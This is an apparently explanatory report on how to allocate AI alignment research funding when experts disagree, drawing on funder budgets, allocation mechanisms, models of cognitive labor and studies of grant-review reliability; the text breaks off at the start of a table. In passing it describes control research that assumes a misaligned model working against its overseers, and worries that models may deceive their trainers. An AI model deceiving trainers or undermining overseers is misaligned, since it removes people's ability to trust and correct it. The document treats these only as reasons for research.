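# How to allocate alignment research funding when experts disagree

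## What has to be chosen, and how much money is involved

AI alignment research is technical work that aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Much of it is motivated by the worry that a future, highly capable system might pursue aims its developers never meant to give it, and that people might notice too late. AI companies do a large part of this research with their own staff. Universities, nonprofit groups and independent researchers also do it, and many of them depend on grants. Grantmakers cannot fund everything, and the experts they consult disagree about what is worth funding.

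Much of the disagreement is between agendas, which are lines of alignment research with their own accounts of the problem and what would solve it. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, lists dozens. One of the largest is iterative alignment, in which developers train a model on feedback about its outputs and keep correcting what goes wrong. Arb estimates that more than 500 people work on it full-time. According to Arb, the case for it depends on several assumptions, including that AI progress will be fairly smooth and that models will find it hard to deceive their trainers without practice. Control researchers plan for a model that is already misaligned and working against its overseers, and study what monitoring and restrictions would still let people get useful work out of it. Arb estimates that 5 to 50 people work on control.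 Interpretability researchers try to read a model's internal computations so that nobody has to take its outward behavior on trust. Agent foundations researchers do more theoretical work, trying to define goals and agency precisely.

A researcher can support both control and iterative alignment, since planning for the worst case is different from expecting it. But many people doubt the other camps. One participant in CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, a 2026 online survey, thought agent foundations was neglected relative to everything else, interpretability was probably insufficient, and reinforcement learning (training by reward, a staple of iterative alignment) was very dangerous. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reports a similar split over conceptual research, his term for work that people can judge only by thinking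 and arguing about it. He says some people in the field think this is basically the only kind that matters, while others think it is basically irrelevant. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on the subject, complaining that effective altruists had argued for ten years over whether to believe him or the researcher Paul Christiano, and still could not tell who was right.

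### Why a funder cannot just see what worked

In many fields a funder can back several approaches and later give more to whichever succeeded, but alignment funders can do this only in part. The harm they want to prevent would come from systems that do not exist yet, so a project can look successful for years without anyone learning whether it lowered the risk. Baig, Joren and Benton's *TASTE* (2026) explains that judging safety research so often comes down to opinion because much of the work involves forecasting the risks of future systems, and there is no ground truth to check the forecasts against. Their online summary of the paper adds that, to show a method detects deception, a researcher has to know what the model believed and intended, which is itself hard to establish.

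Some kinds of alignment research are much harder to evaluate than others. Carlsmith distinguishes research that tries to improve a metric, research that resembles ordinary experimental science, and conceptual research. Progress on a metric is easy to check, and scientists have a good record of judging experiments, even though they argue over how to interpret them. Conceptual work can't be checked in either way, at least at first. His examples include three 2018 proposals for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, one of which has two AIs debate each other in front of a human judge. Researchers can now run experiments on these ideas, but nobody could test them properly in 2018, so funders had to judge them by the arguments alone.

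Some alignment failures can be measured today, though. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) points to public benchmarks for deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), and uses such benchmarks to show that AI agents could find training methods that reduced ten kinds of failure. Bad results can also change what people work on. In a report on Arb's list for 2025, a Google DeepMind interpretability team found that one of its tools did poorly on practical tasks and announced that it was giving that line of research a lower priority.

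So a funder does get some feedback, but it mostly shows how a method performs on present models. The dispute between agendas is largely about whether that performance will carry over to much more capable ones. *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), says a good test must cope with models that might actively try to deceive their testers, among other things. A funder who trusted benchmark scores alone would also tend to favor the agendas that produce them, whether or not those agendas matter most.

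Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, says in its hiring post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that its staff have learned from more than a decade of watching what their grants did or did not achieve. That experience is probably a good guide to which teams deliver, but it is much weaker evidence on whether their work will turn out to be needed.

### Five allocation mechanisms

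If results cannot settle which research to fund, grants depend heavily on whose opinions count and how. An allocation mechanism consists of a rule for turning a budget and a set of opinions into grants, and the people who apply that rule. This comparison covers five mechanisms.

In donor-driven funding, individual donors decide for each grant or funding round, or choose whose judgment to follow. One form is regranting, where a donor gives someone a budget to make grants at their own discretion. A foundation grant is found, investigated and approved by the staff of a standing philanthropic organization. A program manager is hired by a funder to run a research program, with authority to select, steer and stop projects. An open call is a public competition in which anyone eligible may apply, reviewers score the proposals, and the funder normally rejects those below a certain score or rank, called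 the funding line. A partial lottery adds a random draw among proposals that reviewers have judged fundable or cannot rank against one another.

Four questions bring out the differences. The answers below describe each mechanism in its pure form.

| Mechanism | Who finds the proposals? | Who decides? | How do opinions combine? | Who can stop a grant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor-driven funding | Donors, their advisers, or applicants to a round | The donor, or people the donor has chosen | Often they don't; some donors use a formula | The donor |
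| Foundation grant | Staff, helped by some applications | An investigator and an approver | Discussion among staff | The approver |
| Program manager | The manager, who recruits teams | The manager | The manager weighs advice privately | The manager, even after work begins |
| Open call | Applicants | A review panel, with the funder's consent | Averaged or ranked scores | Reviewers, by scoring it below the funding line |
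| Partial lottery | Applicants | Reviewers, then a draw | Reviewers agree only on what is fundable | Reviewers at the screening stage; after that, bad luck |

The last two columns matter most when experts disagree. Suppose one good judge thinks a proposal is brilliant and four others think it is worthless. If the enthusiast is a regrantor, they can fund it the same week. An open call that averages scores will almost certainly reject it, and so will a partial lottery if the four skeptics can keep it out of the draw. A foundation might fund or reject it, depending on whether the enthusiast is the investigator and how much the approver defers to the investigator.

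In practice, funders mix these mechanisms. Coefficient Giving, a foundation, funds some proposals submitted through public requests, renews grants to past recipients, and recruits founders for organizations it thinks should exist. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main donor is the Estonian programmer Jaan Tallinn, takes applications from the public, and evaluators value each one through a procedure called the S-process. SFF also runs a faster track on which around 40 people can each approve grants from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). This track is regranting within a donor-driven round, though the round looks like an open call to applicants. Manifund, a funding platform, describes no alignment funder that uses a lottery, so evidence on lotteries must come from other fields.

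People left out of the formal description of a funding process can also have the power to stop a grant. In SFF's 2026 main round, the company running the process declined to facilitate some applications that evaluators had recommended. A few days after publishing its recommendations, the fund withdrew one because of public statements by the recipient. SFF had also consulted a panel of nine outside organizations about contested grants, and the company later corrected messages that had wrongly said the panel could approve or veto them.

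### Three causes of disagreement

Experts can score the same proposal differently for different reasons, and a funding mechanism that works well for one kind of disagreement may work badly for another. The best direct evidence from within the field comes from Baig and colleagues. They recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience and had four of them score each of 135 short proposals, all written by an AI model. Pairs of researchers then discussed their differences. The team recorded the conversations and used a language model to sort 129 disagreements by main cause.

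In 17% of cases, the main cause was that one of the two reviewers had misread the proposal. For example, a reviewer might mistake a plan to test existing monitors for a plan to build new ones, and mark it down for being too ambitious. Confusing text was the main cause in another 6%, and ignorance of relevant earlier work in 9%. Reviewers had about six minutes to read each proposal alone and four to discuss it, so a funder who reads more slowly should make fewer of these mistakes.

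Different standards explained 21%. The researchers understood the proposal but weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently. In one conversation, two researchers discussed a proposal to check whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces. One liked it as the simplest first step, while the other thought it lacked novelty and preferred a rival idea. They understood each other well by the end, but their rankings barely changed.

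Funders differ in the same way. In the comments under Coefficient Giving's hiring post, someone who had worked as an SFF evaluator named five organizations that they thought could each use another $10 million well, and asked why these organizations still had room for more funding. Part of the reply was that spending can do more good than harm and still fall short of the foundation's bar for return on investment.

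The largest category, at 23%, was different beliefs about the facts, such as how well a technique will generalize or how future AIs will behave. These beliefs vary widely even among people who build the systems. Arb collected public statements from leaders of five large AI companies on the probability of an AI catastrophe, and the figures ran from about zero to 25%. Beliefs about timing directly affect budgets. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of that grantmaking says transformative AI may arrive within a few years and gives this as a reason for larger and faster grants. A funder who expected to wait thirty years would have less reason to hurry and more patience for slow theoretical work.

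These percentages are rough. The sample was small, a model sorted the disagreements, and nearly a fifth of them fitted no category. All the proposals were also for empirical research, so disagreement about whether conceptual work matters at all could hardly show up. The share due to beliefs is probably higher across the whole field. The distinction is still useful because each kind of disagreement needs a different remedy. A second reading or a short conversation can fix an error. Rereading won't settle how much novelty is worth, so somebody has to choose the standard. Evidence could in principle settle a dispute about future AI systems, but it may not arrive until after the money has been spent.

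### The size of the budget

Manifund maintains a table of the main philanthropic funders. The November 1, 2026 version totals about $566 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected for 2026. The figures are in millions of dollars, with each funder's share of the year's total in parentheses.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 (72%) | 1,000 (54%) |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 (13%) |
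| Longview Philanthropy | 60 (11%) | 200 (11%) |
| Macroscopic | 30 (5%) | 100 (5%) |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 (5%) |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 (6%) | 64 (3%) |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 (2%) |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 (3%) | 40 (2%) |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 (2%) | 20 (1%) |
| Four smaller funders | 7 (1%) | 33 (2%) |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Many of these numbers are best guesses from public information, and they can change quickly. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) put the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new donor-driven fund, at around $20 million, less than half the November figure. Some money appears twice, such as when Coefficient Giving supports BlueDot Impact, one of the smaller funders, which then makes grants. Manifund does not think this double counting changes the overall picture much.

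The OpenAI Foundation's entry is probably the least well supported of the large ones. It is based on a June statement that the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants, and by November the foundation had still not published a list of them. Without that entry, Coefficient Giving's share for 2026 would be about 62%.

The totals also cover much besides alignment research, including policy work, training programs and, in Macroscopic's case, possibly some animal welfare. Coefficient Giving's own count, which includes technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, is $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, and is on track to exceed $1 billion for 2026. But the table leaves out AI companies' spending on their own safety teams and most government money, such as the UK's Alignment Project.

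Either way, one foundation directs more than half of the philanthropic money, so how its staff handle their disagreements matters more than the rules of any other single funder. Its share fell between 2025 and 2026, which may have somewhat widened the range of opinion with money behind it, but the donors behind the different funds overlap more than the table suggests. Coefficient Giving's main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. In 2026 Moskovitz also became SFF's second donor, covering $29 million of the roughly $63 million recommended in its main round, and he is among the first donors to Lightcone Commons. These funds use different evaluators, so a proposal that one rejects can still win support at another.

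## When theory favors averaging expert opinions and when it favors funding each view

A proposal gets several chances if several funders with different evaluators consider it, but only one if a single panel averages its members' scores. Which arrangement is better depends on why the experts disagree, and on whether the funder wants a good total from all its grants or one outstanding result. Philosophers of science and others have modeled these questions. Their models leave out far too much to be used to set a budget, but they help a funder see which facts matter.

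### What averaging removes

Suppose several reviewers score the same proposals. A simple model treats each score as a sum of three parts:

score = shared merit + the reviewer's lasting view + error

Shared merit is whatever the reviewers as a group would agree on. The lasting view is the difference between the group's opinion of a proposal and the reviewer's own considered opinion, and it would remain if the reviewer reread the proposal next month. Error is the part that would change on a second reading, such as the effect of a misunderstood paragraph or tiredness. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, describe a related model that the Swiss National Science Foundation uses, in which each proposal has a hidden true quality and scores scatter around it because of noise that differs between reviewers.

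Variance, V, measures how much each part varies. Inter-rater reliability, ρ, is the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between proposals rather than between reviewers:

ρ = V(merit) / (V(merit) + V(view) + V(error))

Say the total variance is 100 and merit accounts for 20 of it, so that ρ is 0.2. If three reviewers judge independently and the funder averages their scores, merit still contributes 20, but the other 80 shrinks to a third, or about 27. The average therefore has a reliability of 20/47, or 0.43. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same answer for any number of reviewers, k:

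reliability of the average = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.2, the average score of five reviewers has a reliability of 0.56, and the average of ten has a reliability of 0.71. Reaching 0.8 takes sixteen reviewers, and reaching 0.9 takes thirty-six. Few funders could find sixteen qualified reviewers for every proposal, especially in a field as small as alignment.

The formula treats lasting views and errors alike, but a funder deciding how to handle disagreement needs to distinguish them. Two panels could both have a reliability of 0.2, with error accounting for 70% of the variance in scores and lasting views for 10% in the first panel, and the reverse in the second. A funder could tell them apart by asking the same people to score the same proposals again some months later. The two sets of scores would correlate at 0.3 in the first panel and 0.9 in the second. Averaging helps the first panel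 a great deal because it mostly cancels errors. In the second, it gives a precise estimate of the group's central opinion but discards most of what the individual reviewers believe. If one of them is right and the others are wrong, adding reviewers who share the majority's view won't help.

Alignment reviewers probably fall somewhere between the two, since Baig and colleagues found that both mistakes and lasting differences of opinion divided them.

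Averaging also can't remove mistakes that the reviewers share. If everyone on a panel undervalues unfamiliar methods, that prejudice looks like agreement, so it ends up in the "merit" term and makes the panel seem more reliable.

Some funders have tried giving reviewers a golden ticket, a vote that lets one reviewer secure funding for a proposal the rest of the panel would reject. This makes sense only if the lone supporter knows something the others don't. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) tested the idea on 10,625 papers that a machine learning conference had rejected. It compared rules for choosing extra papers, equal in number to 10% of those accepted each year. One rule picked the papers with the highest average scores. Another picked those with an unusually large gap between the scores of the most enthusiastic reviewer and the next, after adjusting for the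 average and the number of reviewers. The papers with high averages later ranked 7.75 percentile points higher in citations, and the lone-supporter rule did about as well as a random draw.

That is fairly good evidence that reviewers at this conference who were alone in their enthusiasm for a paper were usually wrong, at least as a forecast of citations. It is weaker evidence about golden tickets. The reviewers were scoring papers in the ordinary way, and might have chosen more carefully if each had only one vote. Citations also come from the same community whose average opinion the scores reflect. Finally, Wang compared the average success of the papers each rule chose, which is the wrong test for a funder who wants one big success and can tolerate many failures.

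### Three experts who believe in three different worlds

An example with no error in it shows why that distinction matters. Three experts are each certain of a different account of how future AI systems will behave, and one of them is right. A funder has six proposals and enough money for three. Proposal A is worth 10 if the first expert is right and nothing otherwise. Similarly, B is worth 10 only if the second expert is right, and C only if the third is. D, E and F are each worth 4 whichever expert is right.

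The first expert gives A a score of 10, and the other two give it 0, for an average of 3.3. B and C get the same average. D, E and F each get 4 from everyone, so a panel that averages scores funds those three. If each expert instead picks one proposal, they choose A, B and C.

In each of the three worlds, the panel's choices (D, E and F) produce a total of 12, while the experts' separate choices (A, B and C) produce 10, all from one project. The panel therefore does better if gains add up, but if only the best result counts, the experts choosing separately do better, by 10 to 4. A funder can also mix the two approaches. The table shows the average yield of each mixture, assuming the three worlds are equally likely.

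| Proposals funded | Total value | Value of the best result |
|---|---|---|
| D, E, F | 12 | 4 |
| A, D, E | 11.3 | 6 |
| A, B, D | 10.7 | 8 |
| A, B, C | 10 | 10 |

Each bet that replaces a safe project lowers total value by 0.7 and raises the expected best result by 2. So a funder who cares mainly about the total, but a little about the best result, might fund one or two bets.

The problem here comes from scoring proposals one at a time, not from pooling the experts' opinions. Under the best-result rule, the value of A depends on what else the funder buys, so A can't be scored correctly on its own. A funder could still pool the opinions by giving each expert's world a one-in-three chance, work out the expected best result for every set of three proposals, and arrive at A, B and C.

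The best-result rule fits alignment research if the field is looking for a method that would make a very capable system safe. Developers would need only one that worked, and the failed attempts would use up money and time. Adding up results fits better if safety comes from combining partial protections. Developers can apply better training, monitoring and interpretability tools to the same model, and each may remove some of the risk that the others leave. Chen and colleagues' agents made gains of this sort when they reduced ten kinds of failure in existing models.

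Work on present models therefore looks mostly additive, and the search for methods that would hold up in far more capable systems looks closer to the best-result case. But experts disagree about this for the same reasons they disagree about agendas. Someone who expects AI progress to be fairly smooth can count each small improvement as something to build on, while someone who expects models to become good at deceiving their trainers quite suddenly may count the same improvements as almost worthless. So a funder can't pick a neutral rule before consulting the experts, because the right choice depends on which of them is correct.

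Even under the best-result rule, funding each view is better than funding the safe projects only if one of the three experts is likely enough to be right. If they are all wrong, A, B and C are all worthless. With the numbers above, the chance that one of them is right must exceed 40%.

Developers also have to recognize which method succeeded. If they can adopt only one of the three funded methods and choose it at random, it is worth 3.3 on average, less than the 4 they would get from D. To do better than D, they would need to pick the right method more than 40% of the time. This is a serious difficulty in alignment, where a method can pass every test on present models and still fail later. And if a safe system needs all three projects to succeed, the weakest result determines the total value, so A, B and C together are worth nothing.

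### How many people should work on the less promising method?

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher asks a similar question about scientists. He imagines a community of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build toy models. Everyone agrees that crystallography is more likely to work. If each chemist reasonably picks the better method, they all use crystallography, and nobody finds the structure if crystallography can't reveal it.

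In one version of the model, a method with n people working on it succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is the method's chance of success with unlimited labor, and k measures how quickly extra people bring it toward that limit. For simplicity, Kitcher assumes that at most one of the methods can succeed. With N chemists in all, the number who should use the better method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

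Suppose the limits are 0.6 for crystallography and 0.3 for the other method, k is 0.1, and there are 100 chemists. The formula assigns about 53 of them to crystallography and 47 to the other method, although it is only half as promising. Their combined chance of success is 0.89, compared with 0.60 if all 100 do crystallography, because the first fifty or so people achieve most of what crystallography can offer. With fewer than seven chemists, the formula assigns all of them to crystallography.

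The answer changes if a method needs a critical mass of people before it makes much progress. In a second version of the model, progress is slow at first, speeds up as people join, and then levels off. If bringing one method to that limit takes the whole workforce, everyone should work on the better method. So the model doesn't show that every alignment agenda deserves some money. Two people with a small grant might be able to pursue a theoretical idea, but an agenda that depends on training large models could use up a small grant and produce nothing.

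Kitcher also showed that researchers competing for a prize can divide themselves among methods without anyone in charge. If everyone on the successful method has an equal chance of winning the prize, a crowded method becomes less attractive, and some people leave it. In the example above, about two-thirds of the prize-seekers end up doing crystallography, and the community's chance of success is again about 0.89. But a large community can get stuck with everyone on one method when a single researcher who switches can't achieve much on the other. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who moves a whole group at once. A foundation can do the same by paying for a new team.

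Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, applied this kind of reasoning to the custom of giving all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He argued that the custom allocates resources among research programs, and does so especially efficiently in some situations.

Both models assume that scientists know what everyone else is working on and how each project's chance of success depends on the number of people working on it, as Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) point out in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*. They rebuilt the model as a simulation of 500 scientists choosing between an easier and a harder project with equal payoffs. Each scientist could see only colleagues within a certain distance, on a map where distance stood for how readily people communicate. When scientists could see everyone, they divided themselves well between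 the projects. When they could see only about half as far, most chose the easier project, and at less than about 30% of the full distance nobody chose the harder one, because they didn't know that the easier project already had enough people. Grantmakers who don't tell one another what they are funding could crowd into the same agenda for the same reason.

Unlike the chemists in Kitcher's story, who agree about the odds and need an incentive to spread out, alignment researchers already spread out to some extent because they disagree. A prize would probably help little, since judges would struggle to say who had won it. The practical concern is that a grant panel that averages scores can easily remove the existing variety of approaches.

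### How long should the disagreement last?

Variety has a drawback, since some people keep working on an approach that others could have told them was worse. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modeled this in 2007 and 2010. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes his model and tests it. In the model, scientists choose between an old treatment that succeeds 50% of the time and a new one that succeeds 50.1% of the time. They don't know whether the new one is better or worse. Each scientist starts with a random opinion, uses the treatment that seems better, sees the results that they and their contacts get, and updates by Bayes's rule.

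Zollman found that a group whose members all share results with each other reaches agreement faster but gets the answer wrong more often. An unlucky run with the new treatment reaches the whole group at once. Everyone goes back to the old treatment, so nobody produces the data that would correct the mistake. Sparse communication avoids this by leaving a few people who haven't heard about the bad results, and stubborn initial beliefs can have the same effect. If people are both stubborn and isolated, though, the group may never agree.

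Research on stomach ulcers went wrong in roughly this way. After a large study of biopsies in 1954 found no bacteria living in the human stomach, most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. About thirty years passed before Robin Warren and Barry Marshall persuaded them to take it up again.

Zollman's result is fragile. Rosenstock and colleagues ran at least 10,000 simulations for each of many settings, with groups of 4 to 100 scientists and success rates for the better treatment from 0.501 to 0.7. Sparse communication helped only when the group was small, each round produced little data, and the two treatments were nearly equal. Even a fairly small increase in the better treatment's success rate often removed the benefit. In the easier problems, limiting communication only slowed the scientists down.

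The model is not a good reason for alignment researchers to keep their results from each other. Alignment resembles the hard problems in having few researchers and weak feedback, but the model assumes that every result is at least weak evidence about the right question. Results from present AI systems may not be that kind of evidence about future ones, in which case it matters less who hears about them. A funder who worries about early consensus can pay a few people to continue with an unpopular agenda and still let researchers share all their results.

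### Simulating a central funder

In all of these models, scientists choose their own projects, but in practice many can work only on what a funder approves. Shahar Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* adds a funder. It simulates a research topic as a landscape in which each point is a possible project, similar projects lie close together, and the height of a point is the importance of what the project would discover. Scientists receive grants lasting two to seven years. When a grant ends, its holder moves to the best neighboring project and competes for funding with newcomers, who start at random points. About one applicant in five gets a grant. The simulation runs for fifty years and adds up the importance of everything the scientists complete.

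Avin compared several ways of choosing whom to fund:

- An ideal funder who knows the true height of every point, included as a benchmark.
- Peer review, in which reviewers judge height perfectly within two steps of past or present projects and reject everything farther away.
- A lottery among all applicants.
- Renewal of the original scientists' grants, with no newcomers.
- A mixture called triage, which gives half the money to the best projects that reviewers can judge and draws lots for the other half among those they can't.

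The landscape changes as people work on it. A finished project has no further value. In some runs, an important discovery also makes similar projects less valuable and creates a new hill elsewhere. On landscapes with 10,000 or more possible projects, the lottery and triage did much better than peer review. With all the changes switched on, they came close to the ideal funder. Peer review improved as reviewers saw farther, but triage did better even when reviewers could see four or five steps.

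This result doesn't depend on counting only the best project, because the simulation counts them all. The lottery does better because the reviewers share a blind spot. *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution than Baseline Funding* notes that one might have expected this, since science needs people to look for undiscovered topics as well as work on established ones, and peer review tends to favor established topics.

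How much the result means for real funders depends on how poorly their reviewers judge unfamiliar projects. To justify the two-step limit, Avin cites a study in which review scores dropped sharply once more than 70% of the terms describing a proposal were new to the literature. But reviewers in the simulation either judge a project perfectly or can't see it at all, which he acknowledges is crude. The simulation also assumes that all scientists are equally able, so reviewers have no incompetent applicants to weed out, and that no project does any harm. Avin notes that the changing landscape also rewards exploration, because it lowers the value of nearby projects and creates new ones far away. He warns against basing policy directly on a single idealized model.

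A lottery does well here only because the alternative is flawed. Goldberg and colleagues prove that a funder who knows the correct probabilities and wants the highest expected value never needs to randomize. A lottery's expected value is an average over the choices it might make, and at least one of those choices must be as good as the average. Randomizing can help a funder who can't assign probabilities and wants to guard against the worst case. If the funder can't rank two proposals, a coin toss gives an even chance of funding the better one, while a fixed choice may have no chance of doing so. Deciding which proposals should enter the draw is harder, and funders that run lotteries have solved this problem in different ways.

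### When the most optimistic funder decides

If a bad project can only waste money, having independent funders is attractive because a good proposal needs to convince just one of them. But some research can do damage. An alignment project might also make AI systems more capable, for example, or publish a method for getting around safeguards. Independent funding is then a problem, because a harmful project also needs only one funder's approval.

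Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyze the general case. Several people want what is best for everyone, and any one of them can take an action that affects all. Each estimates the action's value with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Even though nobody's estimates are too optimistic on average, the action happens too often, because the highest estimate decides. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, and only one of them had to think it harmless for rabbits to be released.

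If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, V the true value of the action and N the number of people, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − F(−V)^N

If a harmful project has a true value of −1 and funders' estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, a single funder would approve it 16% of the time. At least one of four independent funders would approve it about 50% of the time, and at least one of ten would do so 82% of the time. If the roughly 40 people who can approve grants on SFF's faster track all considered the project separately, approval would be almost certain. The true figures would be lower because real evaluators talk to each other and have read the same papers, so their errors overlap. Five funders would approve the project about 1% of the time if they averaged their estimates and about 3% of the time if they took a majority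 vote, compared with 58% if each could act alone.

Giving everybody a veto creates the opposite problem, where good projects get blocked. If a project is worth +1 and any of five people can block it, there is a 58% chance that somebody will. Bostrom and colleagues count this as the same curse, since one person with an extreme estimate again decides for everyone.

They suggest several remedies. Funders can share their information first, although they may still disagree afterwards. They can defer to a majority vote or let one of them decide. If they can't communicate, each can require a higher estimated value before funding a project. When projects are worth zero on average, and their values vary as much as the errors in funders' estimates, the best threshold is 0.54 for two funders and 1 for four, instead of zero.

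History gives some reason to doubt that people should defer more. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that mavericks who ignored their contemporaries seem to have been responsible for much progress, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers as an awkward case for their principle. An online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues respond to the historical evidence by suggesting that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse pushed them in a useful direction. They think this discouragement has probably weakened in science since the Enlightenment.

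For alignment funders, much depends on whether a disputed project is unpromising or dangerous. If skeptics think it will fail, its one supporter can fund it at little risk to anyone else. If they think it will succeed and make things worse, the supporter has reason to ask what they know and give their answer real weight. Funders could cooperate in judging whether a project is dangerous and decide independently whether it is promising. An advisory panel without a veto, like SFF's, is one way to consult widely without letting a single objector decide.

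## How far reviewers agree in controlled studies

How much these choices matter depends on how much reviewers disagree in practice. If five experts nearly always ranked proposals in the same order, a funder could ask any one of them instead of convening a panel. Researchers in other fields have measured agreement by giving the same proposals to more than one set of reviewers, and Baig and colleagues did something similar for AI safety. These studies show how much a funding decision depends on the choice of reviewers, but they don't measure accuracy, since reviewers can agree and all be wrong.

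### Would other reviewers have funded the same proposals?

In an early experiment, published in 1981 by Cole, Cole and Simon, new reviewers judged 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation, which had funded half and refused half. Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011), in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, report that the decision changed for 25% of the proposals. Tossing a coin would have changed about 50%.

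In 2012, Fogelholm and colleagues compared two panels by randomly dividing 30 reviewers between them and having both panels judge the same 65 applications to the Academy of Finland's health research council. According to Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, the panels' discussions did not improve reliability. Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding (2017), in *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, put the study's inter-rater reliability at about 0.23.

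Running a second set of panels is expensive, so Graves and colleagues estimated the role of luck from existing scores. In 2009 Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council had 45 panels, each with 7 to 13 members, score 2,705 proposals. It funded the 620 whose average scores were above the funding line. Graves and colleagues simulated slightly different panels by drawing at random from the scores each panel's members had given, so a simulated panel might count one member twice and leave another out. They then ranked the proposals again and checked which ones crossed the line.

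In the simulations, 255 proposals (9%) were always funded, 1,662 (61%) were never funded, and 788 (29%) were funded only some of the time. Of the 620 proposals that were actually funded, 59% missed out in at least one simulation.

The 59% figure counts every winner that lost in at least one simulation, so it isn't a typical winner's chance of losing. But the simulated panels consisted of people who had sat through the same discussion, so their scores were probably more alike than those of strangers would be. Graves and colleagues expected two independent panels to differ more than the simulated ones did. Results were also much more consistent for some panels than for others. In one panel, every member gave the same score to six proposals, which won in every simulation. In another, only one proposal always won, and one of the others ranked anywhere from fifth to last.

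In these results, many more proposals were certain to lose than certain to win. The low success rate explains part of this, but reviewers also seem to agree more readily about weak proposals. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was good enough to fund for 81% to 82% of the poorer applications, but for only 33% to 35% of the top ones. The scale exaggerates the difference, since "not fundable" covered scores from 2 to 5 and "fundable" only those from 1 to 1.9. Two reviewers could therefore differ by a whole point about a bad application and still both reject it. Even so, a funder can have more confidence in a panel's rejection of the weakest proposals than in its choice among the best.

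### Did reviewers really agree on nothing?

Most later studies report the inter-rater reliability of a single review, which the averaging formula can turn into the reliability of a panel. The most discouraging result comes from a study of applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018). Pier, Brauer and colleagues had 43 reviewers rate and write critiques of 25 applications. They found no agreement, with an estimated reliability of exactly zero (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.14), and concluded that the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research.

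Erosheva, Martinková and Lee replied in *When zero may not be zero* (2021) that the applications were too similar in quality to test the reviewers. NIH had eventually funded all 25, which Erosheva and colleagues place in roughly the top 18% of submissions. If proposals hardly differ in quality, measured reliability will be low even if reviewers read them carefully. Judges who can tell a professional pianist from a beginner may still disagree about the finalists in a competition.

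Erosheva and colleagues used ordinary reviews covering the whole range of submissions to show how much estimated reliability could fall when only the top applications are included. In a random sample of 2,076 NIH applications, a single review had a reliability of 0.34 and the average of three had 0.61. For 72 applications reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences, the figures were similar, at 0.37 and 0.64. But when the team kept only the applications with the best average scores, the NIH estimate fell to exactly zero once fewer than 69% of them remained. They also point out that with only two or three reviews per application, the usual method can give an estimate of zero even when the true reliability is higher.

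They are right that a narrow range lowers reliability, but their test probably exaggerates the effect. They picked the top applications using the same scores whose agreement they then measured, which automatically pushes the remaining averages closer together. In the study by Pier and colleagues, other people had selected the applications.

Suppose a single review has a reliability of 0.34 across all submissions, and both merit and errors follow normal distributions. If a three-person panel picks the top 18% and new reviewers score only those, a rough calculation puts the reliability of a single new review at about 0.21. If the panel could pick the true top 18%, the figure would be about 0.10, which is inside the confidence interval around zero. So the narrow range can explain much of the result, and the small sample could account for the rest.

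The 25 applications were also a little more varied than "funded by NIH" suggests. Pier and colleagues report in their 2017 paper that nine were the original versions of proposals that NIH rejected at first and funded after revision.

*How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) used scores from 412 scientists who each reviewed three of 48 NIH applications, so every application had about 26 reviewers. NIH had funded half of the applications on first submission and the other half only after revision, but the reviewers saw the original versions of all of them. The average score from three reviewers had a reliability of 0.2, and reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers.

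The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), began with 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review was between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder. The table compares these results. Its figures for three Norwegian reviews and for a single review in Forscher and colleagues' study are calculated with the averaging formula.

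| Source of the scores | Applications | Range of quality | One review | Average of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIBS (Erosheva and colleagues) | 72 | Full | 0.37 | 0.64 |
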